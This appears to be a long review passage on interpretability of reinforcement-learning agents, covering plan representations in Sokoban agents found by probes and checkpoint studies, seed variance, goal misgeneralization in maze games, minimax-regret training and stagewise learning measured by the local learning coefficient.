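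Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues presented *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. They found that the network stores future moves in particular channels, which they call path channels, each for one direction. For example, a high value at one square of the "right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it to the right.

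The researchers then examined the kernels, the small grids of weights through which one channel influences another. These turned out to encode how each possible action changes a position. Suppose the plan is to push a box right from square x. The box will then be on the next square, x + 1, so a kernel that copies activation one square to the right can extend the plan with another push from there. In simplified form, for a straight path:

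new right(x + 1) = old right(x + 1) + w × old right(x)

where w is a positive weight. The real network also has gates and many other inputs. The weight pattern nevertheless contains a piece of knowledge about the game, namely where a box ends up after a push, and the researchers describe it as part of a learned transition model. The construction starts at the boxes and at the targets, which agrees with the two-way search that Bush and colleagues thought they saw in their probe results.

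This account also gives a reason why thinking steps could help. Suppose, for illustration, that a path grew by one square at each end per internal tick. DRC(3,3) could then add about six squares per environment step, though the real rate may be faster because three layers work on the plan at once. A long path would take several steps to join up, and an agent that had to move before then would be acting on an unfinished plan. A process of this kind would produce the pattern the team observed in 2024, when levels with longer solutions tended to need more thinking steps.

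The mechanism gives a stronger reason to talk about planning than the planning effect alone, because it includes a way of working out where actions lead. The researchers who described it acknowledge that it only partly explains the trained network, and it leaves open when the path channels formed. The obvious way to find out is to study the checkpoints released in 2024. Within one run, a channel should usually keep its role between checkpoints, so researchers could start from a path channel in the final network and trace it backwards. They could record when its values begin to predict pushes, when its kernels take on the pattern that extends a path, and when changing its values begins to change the agent's moves. If all of this happened shortly before thinking steps began to help, the early planning effect would probably depend on the same mechanism. If thinking steps helped well before the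 kernels had formed, the early effect would need another explanation, such as extra time to spread information across the board.

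## 2025: Probing for plans at fifty checkpoints and in other architectures

FAR AI's checkpoints show when thinking steps began to help a Sokoban agent, but not whether the network contained a plan by then. Bush and colleagues measured both in their own training run. They used probes to read plans from the finished agent, tested whether it acts on them, and then applied the same kind of probe to fifty checkpoints from early in the run.

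The main agent is a DRC(3,3) that trained on the 900,000 unfiltered levels for 250 million steps, about an eighth as many as the FAR AI networks. It solved 97.3 per cent of unseen levels of the same difficulty. It receives a code for each square of the 8×8 board rather than a picture. Each code gives one of seven states, such as wall, empty target or box on a target.

### Two concepts for each square

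Only the player and the boxes move in Sokoban, so the team guessed that an agent that plans would track two things for every square. The agent approach direction is the direction from which the player will next enter the square. The box push direction is the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never, where "never" means the event won't happen in the rest of the episode.

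Suppose a box is on square A, with squares B and C to its right, and the agent pushes it from A to C and leaves it there. At the start, the box push direction label is "right" for A and B and "never" for C. Once the box has left A, the label for A changes to "never", unless another box will pass over it later. The labels describe what the agent will do from the current step onwards, so researchers can fill them in only after watching the whole episode.

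One concept covers the player entering a square and the other covers a box leaving it, because the player pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square. The team also tried the opposite pair, the direction in which the player leaves a square and the direction in which a box arrives. Small probes predicted these less well, especially for the player. Probes that predicted only whether the player or a box would use a square, without the direction, did only slightly better than the original probes, so the activations seem to contain the directions as well.

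The researchers tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of upcoming moves. They gave linear probes access to a whole layer and trained them to predict the agent's action between one and ten steps ahead. These probes did only a little better than probes given only the board. A linear probe could miss a list stored in a more complicated form, but the results suggest that this agent's plan is more like a map with arrows on it.

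### Probe scores for the finished agent

A 1×1 probe takes as input only the 32 numbers in one layer's memory for one square. It has 32 weights for each of the five classes, or 160 in total, which is too few to compute a route by itself. A 3×3 probe also uses the eight neighbouring squares and has 1,440 weights. The team trained each probe with five seeds on about 106,600 steps from 3,000 episodes, and tested it on about 25,700 steps from 1,000 episodes on other levels.

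Plain accuracy would be a misleading score here, because the player never enters most squares again and hardly any square will have a box pushed off it. If 90 per cent of squares have the label "never", a probe that always answers "never" is right 90 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five classes. If P is the share of predictions that are right and R the share of true cases found,

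F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

macro F1 = (F1_up + F1_down + F1_left + F1_right + F1_never) / 5

Each class counts equally, however rare it is, so the probe that always answers "never" gets a macro F1 of only 0.19.

As a baseline, the team trained probes of the same size on the board itself. These are the macro F1 scores, calculated from the class scores that Bush and colleagues report:

| Input to the probe | Agent approach, 1×1 | Agent approach, 3×3 | Box push, 1×1 | Box push, 3×3 |
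|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Board only | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

Widening the probe's view from one square to nine doubles the baseline score but adds at most 0.08 to the scores for the network's activations. The network must therefore store most of what it computes about a square at the matching position in its memory.

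The baseline is easy to beat, though. A 1×1 probe on the board gets only the contents of its own square, such as a box, and not the positions of walls or targets elsewhere, while the network's activations at that square already reflect the whole board. The large gap shows that the network combines information from different squares, but not how much of this a less capable network would also do. An untrained DRC would be a stricter baseline, and the earliest checkpoints are close to one.

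### How the plan develops before the first move

Applying the probes to every square at once produces a map of arrows. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the arrows mostly join into routes that connect particular boxes to particular targets. The routes for the boxes contain fewer mistakes than those for the player, and most mistakes disappear within a few steps.

The researchers then gave the agent five thinking steps in each of 1,000 episodes and read the plan after each of the 15 internal ticks. Macro F1 rose over these ticks at all three layers. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a summary by the paper's first author, argues that there would be no particular reason to expect this improvement if the agent merely looked up memorised responses.

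A test with corridors links the improvement to distance. The team built 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths, using the trap described earlier, in which a quick push onto the near target seals off the far box. To solve at least half the levels of a given length, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. Each thinking step made up for roughly four more squares of corridor, or slightly more than one square per tick.

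In the decoded plans, the player's route grew backwards from the far box until it reached the corridor entrance, and the agent then changed its plan for the near box. This is consistent with a search that takes longer over greater distances. Information simply spreading across the board would also take longer to go farther, but the DRC's filters can carry a signal up to nine squares per step. The route grew more slowly than that, which suggests that the network does more than pass a signal along.

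The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mainly from selected examples. In some, the agent first plans to push two boxes to the same target and then sends one of them elsewhere. When the researchers added a wall across the planned route during play, the agent found another way in all five examples they show. When they opened a shorter route by removing a wall, the agent switched in three examples and kept the longer route in two. They conjecture that the agent stops looking once it has a complete route. If so, it repairs plans that fail but doesn't reliably compare a working plan with a better one. That would help explain why Taufeeque and colleagues found no values attached to candidate plans in a similar network.

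### Rewriting the plan in the finished agent

To test whether the agent uses the map, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. In "Agent-Shortcut" levels the player can take either route to the area with the boxes, and in "Box-Shortcut" levels the player can push one box along either route to a target. Without interference, the agent takes the short route. The researchers drew 25 levels of each type and reflected and rotated them to get 200.

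The intervention had two parts. At every step, the researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route, and stopped once the player had entered that square or pushed the box off it. They counted a success only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar size. The table gives the average success rate over five sets of vectors, with the standard deviation in brackets:

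| Layer edited | Agent routes, probe vectors | Agent routes, random vectors | Box routes, probe vectors | Box routes, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (0.5) | 33.7% (32.7) | 56.2% (1.4) | 31.5% (13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% (1.9) | 29.8% (36.8) | 72.7% (1.1) | 30.9% (25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% (0.0) | 27.8% (37.9) | 80.6% (2.4) | 4.1% (5.4) |

The results are clearest at the final layer, where the edits succeeded in 98.8 per cent of cases for the player's route, against 27.8 per cent for random vectors. For the boxes' routes, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent. The box result is the stronger evidence despite its lower success rate, because random vectors almost never had the desired effect, so the content of the edit clearly matters. Random vectors had very uneven effects on the player's route. Their average of 27.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 37.9, is possible only if at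 least one of the five random sets succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. Almost any disturbance along the short route may sometimes be enough to send the player the other way.

When the team left out the "never" vectors, success fell in both kinds of level. It fell much more for the player's routes, so the edits to those routes had worked largely by closing off the short route. Weak edits had little effect, and very strong ones also failed, probably because they pushed the activations far outside their normal range.

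While these experiments make the agent play worse, the researchers also tried to make it play better on another set of 200 corridor levels. The agent solved none of these levels by default but most of them with thinking steps. The researchers replaced the thinking steps with an edit, writing in either that the player would later step into the corridor or that the player would push the near box out of the way. Both edits let the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed, though each worked only at some layers.

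The edit to the player's route contains no instruction about the near box, yet it worked very well at layer 2, where the edit to the box's route did no better than random vectors. To benefit from the player-route edit, the network had to detect that a box at the mouth of the corridor would conflict with the player's later route. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects such conflicts at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3. The experiment also links the stored plan to the planning effect, because writing in one piece of the plan can have the same benefit as giving the agent time to work it out.

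### Fifty checkpoints from one run

The team saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million of 250 million training steps, and measured three things for each checkpoint.

Probe quality, Q(t), is the macro F1 of 1×1 probes for the two concepts. The researchers trained new probes at every checkpoint on 1,000 episodes played by that checkpoint and tested them on another 500.

Plan improvement, R(t), is the rise in macro F1 over the 15 ticks of five thinking steps:

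R(t) = Q₁₅(t) − Q₁(t)

where Q₁ and Q₁₅ are the scores after the first and last tick.

The benefit from thinking, G(t), is the share of 1,000 medium levels that the checkpoint fails without thinking steps and solves with five.

All three rose early in training. By 50 million steps, a fifth of the way through the run, the probes scored only somewhat lower than they did on the finished agent, so most of the representation had already formed. The ability to refine a plan during thinking steps also appeared early. At every layer, checkpoints with better probe scores solved more additional levels when given thinking steps. Checkpoints whose plans improved more over the 15 ticks also solved more additional levels. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans fairly well.

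Bush and colleagues present the results as curves and scatter plots, but they define no threshold for an onset and give no correlation coefficient. The study therefore supports an onset "early in training" better than one at any particular number of steps. The results are consistent with FAR AI's estimate, from a separate run, that a strong planning effect had appeared by 70 million steps.

The study shows that the representation, its improvement during thinking steps and the benefit from those steps appeared over the same period in one training run. The fifty points in each scatter plot are successive checkpoints of one improving network, so G(t) would probably also correlate with the share of easy levels the network solves, and perhaps with the number of boxes it gets onto targets.

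The researchers take the timing as further evidence that the agent uses these representations to plan. The interventions are more direct evidence, but the researchers report them only on agents at the end of training. If the Box-Shortcut edits were repeated at each checkpoint and started to work at about the time thinking steps began to help, it would be much harder to explain the two changes as separate results of general improvement.

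The team's count of additional levels is also generous, because G(t) includes levels the agent solves only with thinking steps but doesn't subtract those it solves only without them. In FAR AI's finished network, the same kind of count would have given 6.9 per cent, while the net gain was 4.6 per cent. The difference could be more serious early in training. If thinking steps only changed which levels an agent solved, adding 5 per cent and losing another 5 per cent, G(t) would be 5 per cent even though the steps were of no use to the agent. An agent that solves almost no levels can't gain many by chance in this way, so G(t) could rise at first just because the agent was getting better at Sokoban. Subtracting the lost levels at each checkpoint would fix this without any new training.

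### Labels that depend on the agent's own behaviour

A less obvious problem with probe quality is that the labels change from one checkpoint to the next, because the correct answer for each square is whatever the agent goes on to do. A score of 0.8 means that the probe is good at predicting what this agent will do, whether or not the agent solves the level.

An untrained agent chooses its moves almost at random, so even someone with perfect access to its activations could not reliably predict the direction from which it would enter a distant square. Training makes the agent's behaviour more regular and easier to predict, which raises the highest score any probe could reach.

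Suppose a network stores an intended direction for each square and a probe reads it perfectly. If the agent follows the stored direction 60 per cent of the time at one checkpoint and 90 per cent at a later one, the probe's accuracy at predicting the agent's moves will rise from 60 to 90 per cent, although the plans are no better. A probe would also score well on an agent with a bad but consistent habit. If the agent always pushed the nearest box towards the nearest target and got it stuck, the probe could learn to predict every move that led to the failure.

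The episodes also differ between checkpoints. Those used to train probes on the finished agent averaged about 36 steps, while an agent that fails a level plays on until the limit of 115 to 120. Data from early checkpoints therefore come largely from long, failed episodes, in which some boxes may be stuck and the player may be wandering. This changes how often each label occurs and how hard it is to predict. Stuck boxes make prediction easier but wandering makes it harder, so the net effect on difficulty is uncertain.

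Plan improvement is less exposed to this problem because it compares two readings of the same agent. The agent is equally regular at tick 1 and tick 15, so regularity alone cannot make the score rise. It can still affect the size of the rise, since improvement in a stored plan shows up more clearly in an agent that follows its plans. The choice of tick 1 as the starting point could also distort the result. The team trained the probes on activations from the last of the three ticks in each step but used them on every tick. At tick 1, the network's memory has only just begun to fill, and a probe may score badly because the activations differ from those it was trained on. Measuring the rise from tick 3 to tick 15 instead would compare activations of the kind used in training.

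A better control would score the plans by whether they work. Researchers could give every checkpoint the same starting boards, decode its box routes before the first move, and have a program check whether the player could follow them to solve the level. Training the probes would still require each checkpoint's own behaviour, but the score would no longer depend on what the agent did next. Since a single wrong arrow can ruin an otherwise good plan, the program could also count how many boxes have a legal route to a separate target. If this count rose along with macro F1, the plans would be getting better.

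A second control would measure how predictable each checkpoint's behaviour has become. Researchers could train a separate network to predict the same labels from the whole board, without access to the agent's activations. If its score rose as fast as the probe's, most of the increase in the probe's macro F1 could come from more regular behaviour. Bush and colleagues report baselines for the finished agent, but these use too little of the board to test this, and their training curves include no baseline. With the method in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, researchers would not need to train new probes, because they could read the plan directly from individual channels, but they would still have to choose what to score the plan against.

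The behavioural finding still holds, because an agent that solves more levels with thinking steps than without them benefits from those steps, however predictable it is. But the rise in probe scores is a doubtful explanation for that benefit, since an agent usually becomes more predictable as it learns to play well, and this alone could raise the scores.

### Agents with different layers and ticks

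Bush and colleagues also tested whether plans appear in other networks. They trained a DRC(1,9), a DRC(9,1) and a 24-block ResNet, which has no memory and so cannot benefit from thinking steps.

| | DRC(3,3) | DRC(1,9) | DRC(9,1) | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers or blocks | 3 | 1 | 9 | 24 |
| Ticks per step | 3 | 9 | 1 | Not recurrent |
| Training steps | 250 million | 100 million | 100 million | 250 million |
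| Unseen levels solved | 97.3% | 84.9% | 94.2% | Not reported |
| Extra medium levels solved with five thinking steps | Shown as a curve | 0.8% | 5.3% | Not applicable |

Probes could read both concepts from all of these networks. The DRC(1,9) has both in its single layer. In the DRC(9,1), probes could clearly read the player's route only at layers 8 and 9 and the box routes only at layers 6 to 8. Both agents' plans also became more accurate during thinking steps. The DRC(9,1) took more moves than the other two DRCs to form a plan, as one would expect with one tick per step.

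Edits with the probe vectors also changed the behaviour of these agents, though the edits had to be four times as strong for the DRC(9,1) and the ResNet. In the DRC(9,1), probes read box routes slightly more accurately at layer 8 than at layer 6, but edits worked much better at layer 6. The later layers may hold a copy of the plan that the network no longer revises. In the checkpoint study, a high probe score at a layer could likewise come from a copy with little influence on the agent's moves.

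In the ResNet, the box probes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and the player probes up to about the sixteenth. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network first works out where the boxes should go and then how the player should move. Edits worked best at the first block, where the probes were less accurate, perhaps because the later blocks could then build on the altered plan. Bush and colleagues show the network's plans for four episodes, and in two of them it had a successful plan by the tenth block. In their conference slides, they call the ResNet evidence preliminary.

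The DRC(1,9) complicates the account from the checkpoints. Its plan is readable, improves with extra time and responds to edits, yet the agent solved only 0.8 per cent more medium levels when given thinking steps. If the team used the same 1,000 levels as in the main study, that is eight levels, so the gain could be partly chance. A readable plan that improves during thinking steps is evidently not enough for a large planning effect. One possible reason is that macro F1 measures agreement with what the agent will do. The plan could settle during the extra ticks, and so predict the agent's moves better, without becoming a better solution.

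The larger gain of the DRC(9,1) does not isolate the effect of ticks, because this agent also has more layers and parameters and was the better player, and there is only one run of each agent. Comparisons with the DRC(3,3) are also uneven because it trained two and a half times as long. Its checkpoint at 100 million steps would be a closer match, but the learning rates may still differ. The team's recipe lowers the rate steadily to zero over a run. If the two smaller studies followed the same schedule, their learning rate had reached zero by 100 million steps, when that of the DRC(3,3) was still at 60 per cent of its starting value.

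The researchers also trained a DRC(3,3) on another game, Mini PacMan, in which the player eats food in a 13×13 maze while ghosts give chase. Probes for agent approach direction, the original target, found little. After some experimenting, the team found that probes could predict which squares the player would enter in the next 16 steps. They settled on this target after the first one failed, so the result needs testing on a newly trained agent. A shorter horizon does make sense here, because moving ghosts can soon make a long plan useless. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* points out that the DRC's grid-shaped memory is especially well suited to Sokoban, and leaves open under what conditions other agents learn to plan.

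Researchers could isolate the effect of ticks by training a DRC(3,1), a DRC(3,3) and a DRC(3,9) for the same number of steps. All three would have the same layers and number of parameters, but the agents with more ticks would do more computation per move, which is the factor under study. With several seeds for each and checkpoints at the same intervals, the comparison could also show whether extra ticks make the planning effect appear earlier in training.

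## 2023 to 2026: Training many agents under each condition

Each of the fifteen maze agents comes from a single training run, so a difference between two of them could come from their cheese regions, their random seeds, or both.

Testing the agents on more mazes does not help much. If each condition has k agents and each agent plays m mazes, the variance of the difference between the two averages is roughly

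2 × (σ²_run + σ²_test / m) / k

where σ²_run is the variance between agents trained with the same recipe and σ²_test is the variance from one test maze to the next. A larger m shrinks only the second term. With k = 1 the first term stays at full size, and estimating it takes at least two agents from the same recipe.

*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports that agents trained in an 8×8 setting with the same environment, network design and update rule, differing only in seed, had success rates in evaluation ranging from about 26 to 67 per cent. Training scores predicted evaluation scores poorly. Two agents with success rates of 39 and 37 per cent in training scored 67 and 39 per cent respectively in evaluation.

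*Why2Speak* (2026), which does not involve mazes, shows how variation between training runs can mislead a comparison of two training recipes. The paper reports three runs with each of two reward objectives, accuracy and faithfulness. On its measure of "behavioural dependence", the accuracy runs scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Training only once with each objective would have produced one of nine possible pairs. Faithfulness scores higher in six of these pairs, accuracy in two, and one is a tie. Each run was statistically significant against its own controls, but those controls test only whether that run shows an effect, not whether another run with the same objective would.

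### A hundred agents for one yellow line

The first large set of repeated runs in the maze began as an attempt to reproduce Langosco and colleagues' finding that an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line. *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning* reports a problem with that test. The agent sees the maze only after the game shrinks it from 512×512 pixels to 64×64, and in a sample of 100 levels this erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20 per cent of the time. In many trials, then, the agent could probably see only one of the objects it was supposed to be choosing between.

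The researchers built a simpler version of the game to remove this and other differences. They redrew the objects in eight pure colours, fixed the maze at 5×5 squares and removed dead ends so that an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. The simpler game also cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes, so they could train 100 agents on the yellow line, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights and the training levels.

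Each agent then played the same 1,000 new levels, in which two objects replaced the yellow line. The researchers measured preference by how often the agent reached a given object first. An agent that pursues only one object will still sometimes step on the other by accident. When they tested an agent with a visible line and an invisible object, it hit the invisible object about 20 per cent of the time, so they counted 80 per cent as a full preference. They measured capability separately, by episode length. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, while a random agent took about 96.

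When the choice was between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents stayed capable and strongly preferred the gem, as in 2022. A few had no preference. When the researchers made the line green, many of the same 100 agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

The explanation is that the network receives a colour image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line in either the red or the green grid, and training doesn't favour one over the other. An agent that relies on the red grid can detect the gem but not a green line, while one that relies on the green grid can detect both.

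The researchers tested this on 100 new agents, using plain black backgrounds. The agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines partly predicted whether it would take the yellow gem over a red line. It explained 56 per cent of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56), less than the researchers had expected.

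Colour channels therefore explain much of the agents' preferences, but not all of them. The yellow gem and the green line are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that relies on that channel but prefers the line must also be responding to something else, probably shape. Agent 8894, named after its seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned about both colour and shape. The researchers trained another 100 agents on a red line against a black background. They expected no goal misgeneralization, because the line was visible in only one channel. Instead, the agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

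The 2022 finding was repeatable, but interpreting it as a preference for colour over shape was too simple. Networks learned to look for different features depending on the seed, and these differences showed in their behaviour only with certain pairs of test objects.

### Outliers at one in 500

For the largest experiment, the researchers trained 512 agents on a white line, which is visible in all three channels. They tested every agent on 1,000 levels for each of 11 pairs of objects, about 5.6 million episodes in all, and then searched the results for agents that behaved unlike the rest.

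Four agents that would have looked like ordinary successes in training behaved unusually when tested. Agent 439 was the only one of the 512 to strongly prefer a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Agent 2875 did worse than a random agent when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Two others showed no preference between the original white line and a yellow one, as though they ignored blue.

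A search through so many measurements will always turn up something odd, and the researchers dismissed one agent's apparently circular preferences as almost certainly a statistical artefact. Agent 439 is harder to dismiss because its preference was strong over 1,000 levels. But one case in 512 leaves it very uncertain how common such agents are, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

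If the true rate is p = 1/500, the chance that k runs include at least one such agent is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For ten runs this is 2 per cent, and for a family of fifteen agents it is 3 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, researchers would need

k = ln(0.05) / ln(0.998) ≈ 1,500

runs. That is about 1,000 hours of computing in the 5×5 maze and 60,000 hours, or nearly seven years on one processor, in the original game. Even the 512 runs had only a 64 per cent chance of including an agent of this kind.

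An outlier is more likely to appear if agents can be unusual in many ways. With ten kinds of outlier, each occurring in 1 in 500 runs and none overlapping, ten runs would have an 18 per cent chance of including at least one. A strange agent in a small family is therefore less surprising than the rarity of its particular behaviour suggests, which is a reason for caution about any pattern that rests on only one of the fifteen agents.

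### Varying how often the goals come apart

The colour study repeated one training recipe and got varied results. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) also repeated training runs, but varied the training levels in a controlled way. It calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still do badly at the intended one. The share of distinguishing levels in training, α, ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0 and 1 as baselines.

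They wrote three games on a 13×13 grid, each modelled on a game from 2022. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is in the top-left corner except in the distinguishing levels, where it can be anywhere. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish normally share a square, but the distinguishing levels place them independently. In Keys and Chests, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

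When α is small, an agent can learn the wrong goal and still score nearly as well as possible. If rewards are scaled so that the return on each level is between 0 and 1, a mouse that always takes the shortest path to the corner loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. Real training never reaches the exact optimum. If it stops within ε of the best average return and α is no larger than ε, the score doesn't rule out the corner-seeking mouse. Misgeneralization is therefore possible but not certain, since a cheese-seeking mouse scores at least as well.

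The alternative in the paper's title is to choose training levels by regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the return the agent gets. An adversary looks for the levels where regret is highest. Against a corner-seeking mouse, it would pick levels with the cheese elsewhere, however rare they were in the original mix. If training brings the worst-case regret to within ε of the minimum, then regret is at most ε on every set of levels, including the ones used after training. (The minimum is zero in these games because the agent sees the whole level.)

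The team compared three ways of choosing levels. Domain randomization, the standard method, draws fresh levels from the fixed mix. Robust prioritized level replay stores 4,096 levels and favours those with the highest estimated regret. ACCEL does the same and also makes altered copies of stored levels. It moves walls or the mouse, but in Cheese in the Corner it does not move the cheese. For both regret-based methods, the team tried two estimates of the best possible return, using either the highest return the agent had achieved on the level or the true maximum, which a program calculated from the map.

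In Cheese in the Corner, the team trained eight agents with different seeds for each combination of method and α. These are the shares at which domain randomization stopped misgeneralizing in the three games:

| Game | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | About 1% |
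| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The figure for the corner is five times that for CoinRun, where placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the problem. All the regret-based methods learned to seek the cheese at 1 per cent, and ACCEL with the true maximum return did well in every game at every share above zero, down to 1 level in 100,000. Its advantage depended on a good estimate of regret. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the cruder estimate did worse than domain randomization, probably because agents rarely happened to get a high return in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated the maximum return there.

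Abdel Sadek and colleagues also checked where the mouse went when it missed the cheese, which the 2022 curve for the fifteen agents had not shown. They scored the finished agents a second time as if the corner had been the goal. Where the score for cheese was low, the score for the corner was high, and the agents still did well on ordinary levels. Most of the failures therefore came from agents that could navigate well but went to the wrong place.

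In the 2022 family, a larger n changed both how often the cheese was away from the corner and how far away it could be. Another experiment varied only the distance, holding α fixed and placing the cheese in distinguishing levels within a c×c square around the corner. Under domain randomization, agents did badly on freely placed cheese at every c. Widening the region alone did not help, at least at that α, so some of the improvement with n in the original family may have come from having a larger share of levels that distinguished the goals.

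The thresholds depended on how the input was encoded and how long the agents trained. The researchers put the dish in six channels of the agent's input and the cheese in one, to make the dish easier to learn. With one channel for each, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small α. In Cheese on a Dish with 1 distinguishing level in 1,000, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million. The result for longer training is based on three seeds.

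Eight runs are enough to show that a difference between α = 0.1 and α = 0.001 is not luck, if the gap is large compared with the spread. They are less informative about what happens near a threshold, because the paper mostly plots averages. An average return halfway between success and failure could mean that every agent sometimes takes the cheese, or that four always do and four never do. The paper's maps of success by cheese position would help distinguish these cases, but they show only the first of each set of eight seeds.

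A training budget can also go toward more conditions. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents from over 100 training pipelines, each on more than 250 unfamiliar environments, to try to predict an agent's behaviour from how it was trained. Using many conditions can reveal a trend even when results from individual agents are noisy, though a surprising result from a single pipeline would still need repeating.

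### Stages on the way to the cheese

None of these results shows what an agent pursued earlier in training. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Timaeus, tracked agents across checkpoints in an even simpler version of Cheese in the Corner. The grid has 11×11 open squares and no inner walls, and the mouse can start anywhere. The cheese is in the top-left corner with probability 1 − α and on a random square with probability α.

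With only 14,520 possible positions of mouse and cheese, the team could calculate an agent's regret exactly and compare its whole policy with a list of simple ones. The agents passed through up to three main phases:

| Phase | What the mouse does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is |
| 2b | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if it lies on the way |
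| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese |

The label 2b distinguishes this policy from 2a, in which the mouse goes to the corner and ignores the cheese. The team counted an agent as being in a phase when its policy's distance from that phase's definition was at most 15 per cent of the greatest possible distance. The study therefore has a stated threshold for each onset, unlike the Sokoban checkpoint studies. The choice of threshold matters somewhat, since stricter ones widened the measured gap between phases 1 and 2b by up to 43 per cent.

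In phase 2b, the mouse essentially heads for the corner and takes the cheese if it lies along the way. In the team's main setting, α is 0.6. By a count of squares, randomly placed cheese lies on a shortest path to the corner only about 29 per cent of the time, so even a perfect phase 2b mouse misses the cheese in more than two fifths of its training episodes. Agents nevertheless stayed in this phase for a surprisingly long time. In the run the team show in detail, the policy was still of this kind after 2,000 of about 8,100 updates, or 1.2 billion steps.

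This order, the corner first and the cheese later, matches the guess in the student project on the n = 5 agent. Elliott and colleagues similarly note that their own agents would have looked like a case of goal misgeneralization if training had stopped during phase 2b. That makes the guess about the n = 5 agent more plausible.

The team trained 14 or 15 agents in each of twelve settings, which combined four values of α from 0.4 to 0.7 with three discount factors. Phase 1 came early in every setting, but the later phases recurred less reliably. With α = 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.98, the team detected all three phases in 23 of 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate between 74 and 99 per cent. But they had chosen this setting because it produced the full sequence most often. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an α of 0.6 or 0.7, every agent skipped phase 2b and went straight from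 phase 1 to heading for the cheese. With α = 0.7 and a discount factor of 0.98, only some agents skipped it. A few runs passed through a further phase in which the mouse took a shortest path to the cheese only when it was on one side of the cheese, for example to its right or in the same column.

The discount factor matters because of what phase 2b improves. A phase 1 mouse always ends up in the corner, but it wastes moves by pushing against the top or left edge. Each wasted move costs about 2 per cent of the reward at a factor of 0.98 and about 1 per cent at 0.99, so a more patient agent has less to gain from learning the direct route. Where the agents did enter phase 2b, the timing was remarkably regular. The number of updates before they entered it was close to

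−180 + 688α + 15.1 / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. The formula's error was at most 9.1 per cent. For the main setting it gives about 990 updates, or 600 million steps. In this small world, the recipe determined the onset far more than the seed did.

### Measuring complexity during training

Elliott and colleagues wanted to know why the stages come in this order, and their answer is that training moves from simple policies to complex ones. They measure complexity by the local learning coefficient, λ. Take a checkpoint and consider the nearby settings of the weights whose regret is within some small ε of its own. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the volume of that set shrinks as

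V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The smaller λ is, the more settings of the weights do almost equally well, and the simpler the policy is in this sense.

The theory describes an idealised learner that weighs every setting of the weights by how well it fits the n episodes seen so far. For large n, it favours the region with the lowest value of

n × regret + λ × log n

The regret term grows faster with n than the λ term, so a simple policy with higher regret can be favored early, and a complex one with lower regret is favored later. The switch happens when n / log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in regret. A corner-seeking policy could therefore remain favored for a long time if cheese-seeking requires a much more precisely specified network and gets only slightly more reward. Actual training adjusts a single network step by step instead of comparing all possible networks, and the researchers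 leave open how the two processes are connected.

To estimate λ, the researchers took a checkpoint, let its weights vary randomly while keeping them close to their starting values, and measured how much the regret rose. Across 25 agents, the average estimates were 28 in phase 1, 126 in phase 2b and 329 in phase 3, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. The estimate rose sharply at the transitions, as regret fell.

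That agrees with the theory, but there is a simpler explanation. A mouse that finds the cheese everywhere has much more skill to lose when its weights are perturbed than one that moves up or left at random, so λ might just be an inverse measure of regret. The team tested this in 23 runs and could reject a linear relationship between λ and regret (p ≈ 0.0001), but the test doesn't rule out a curved one.

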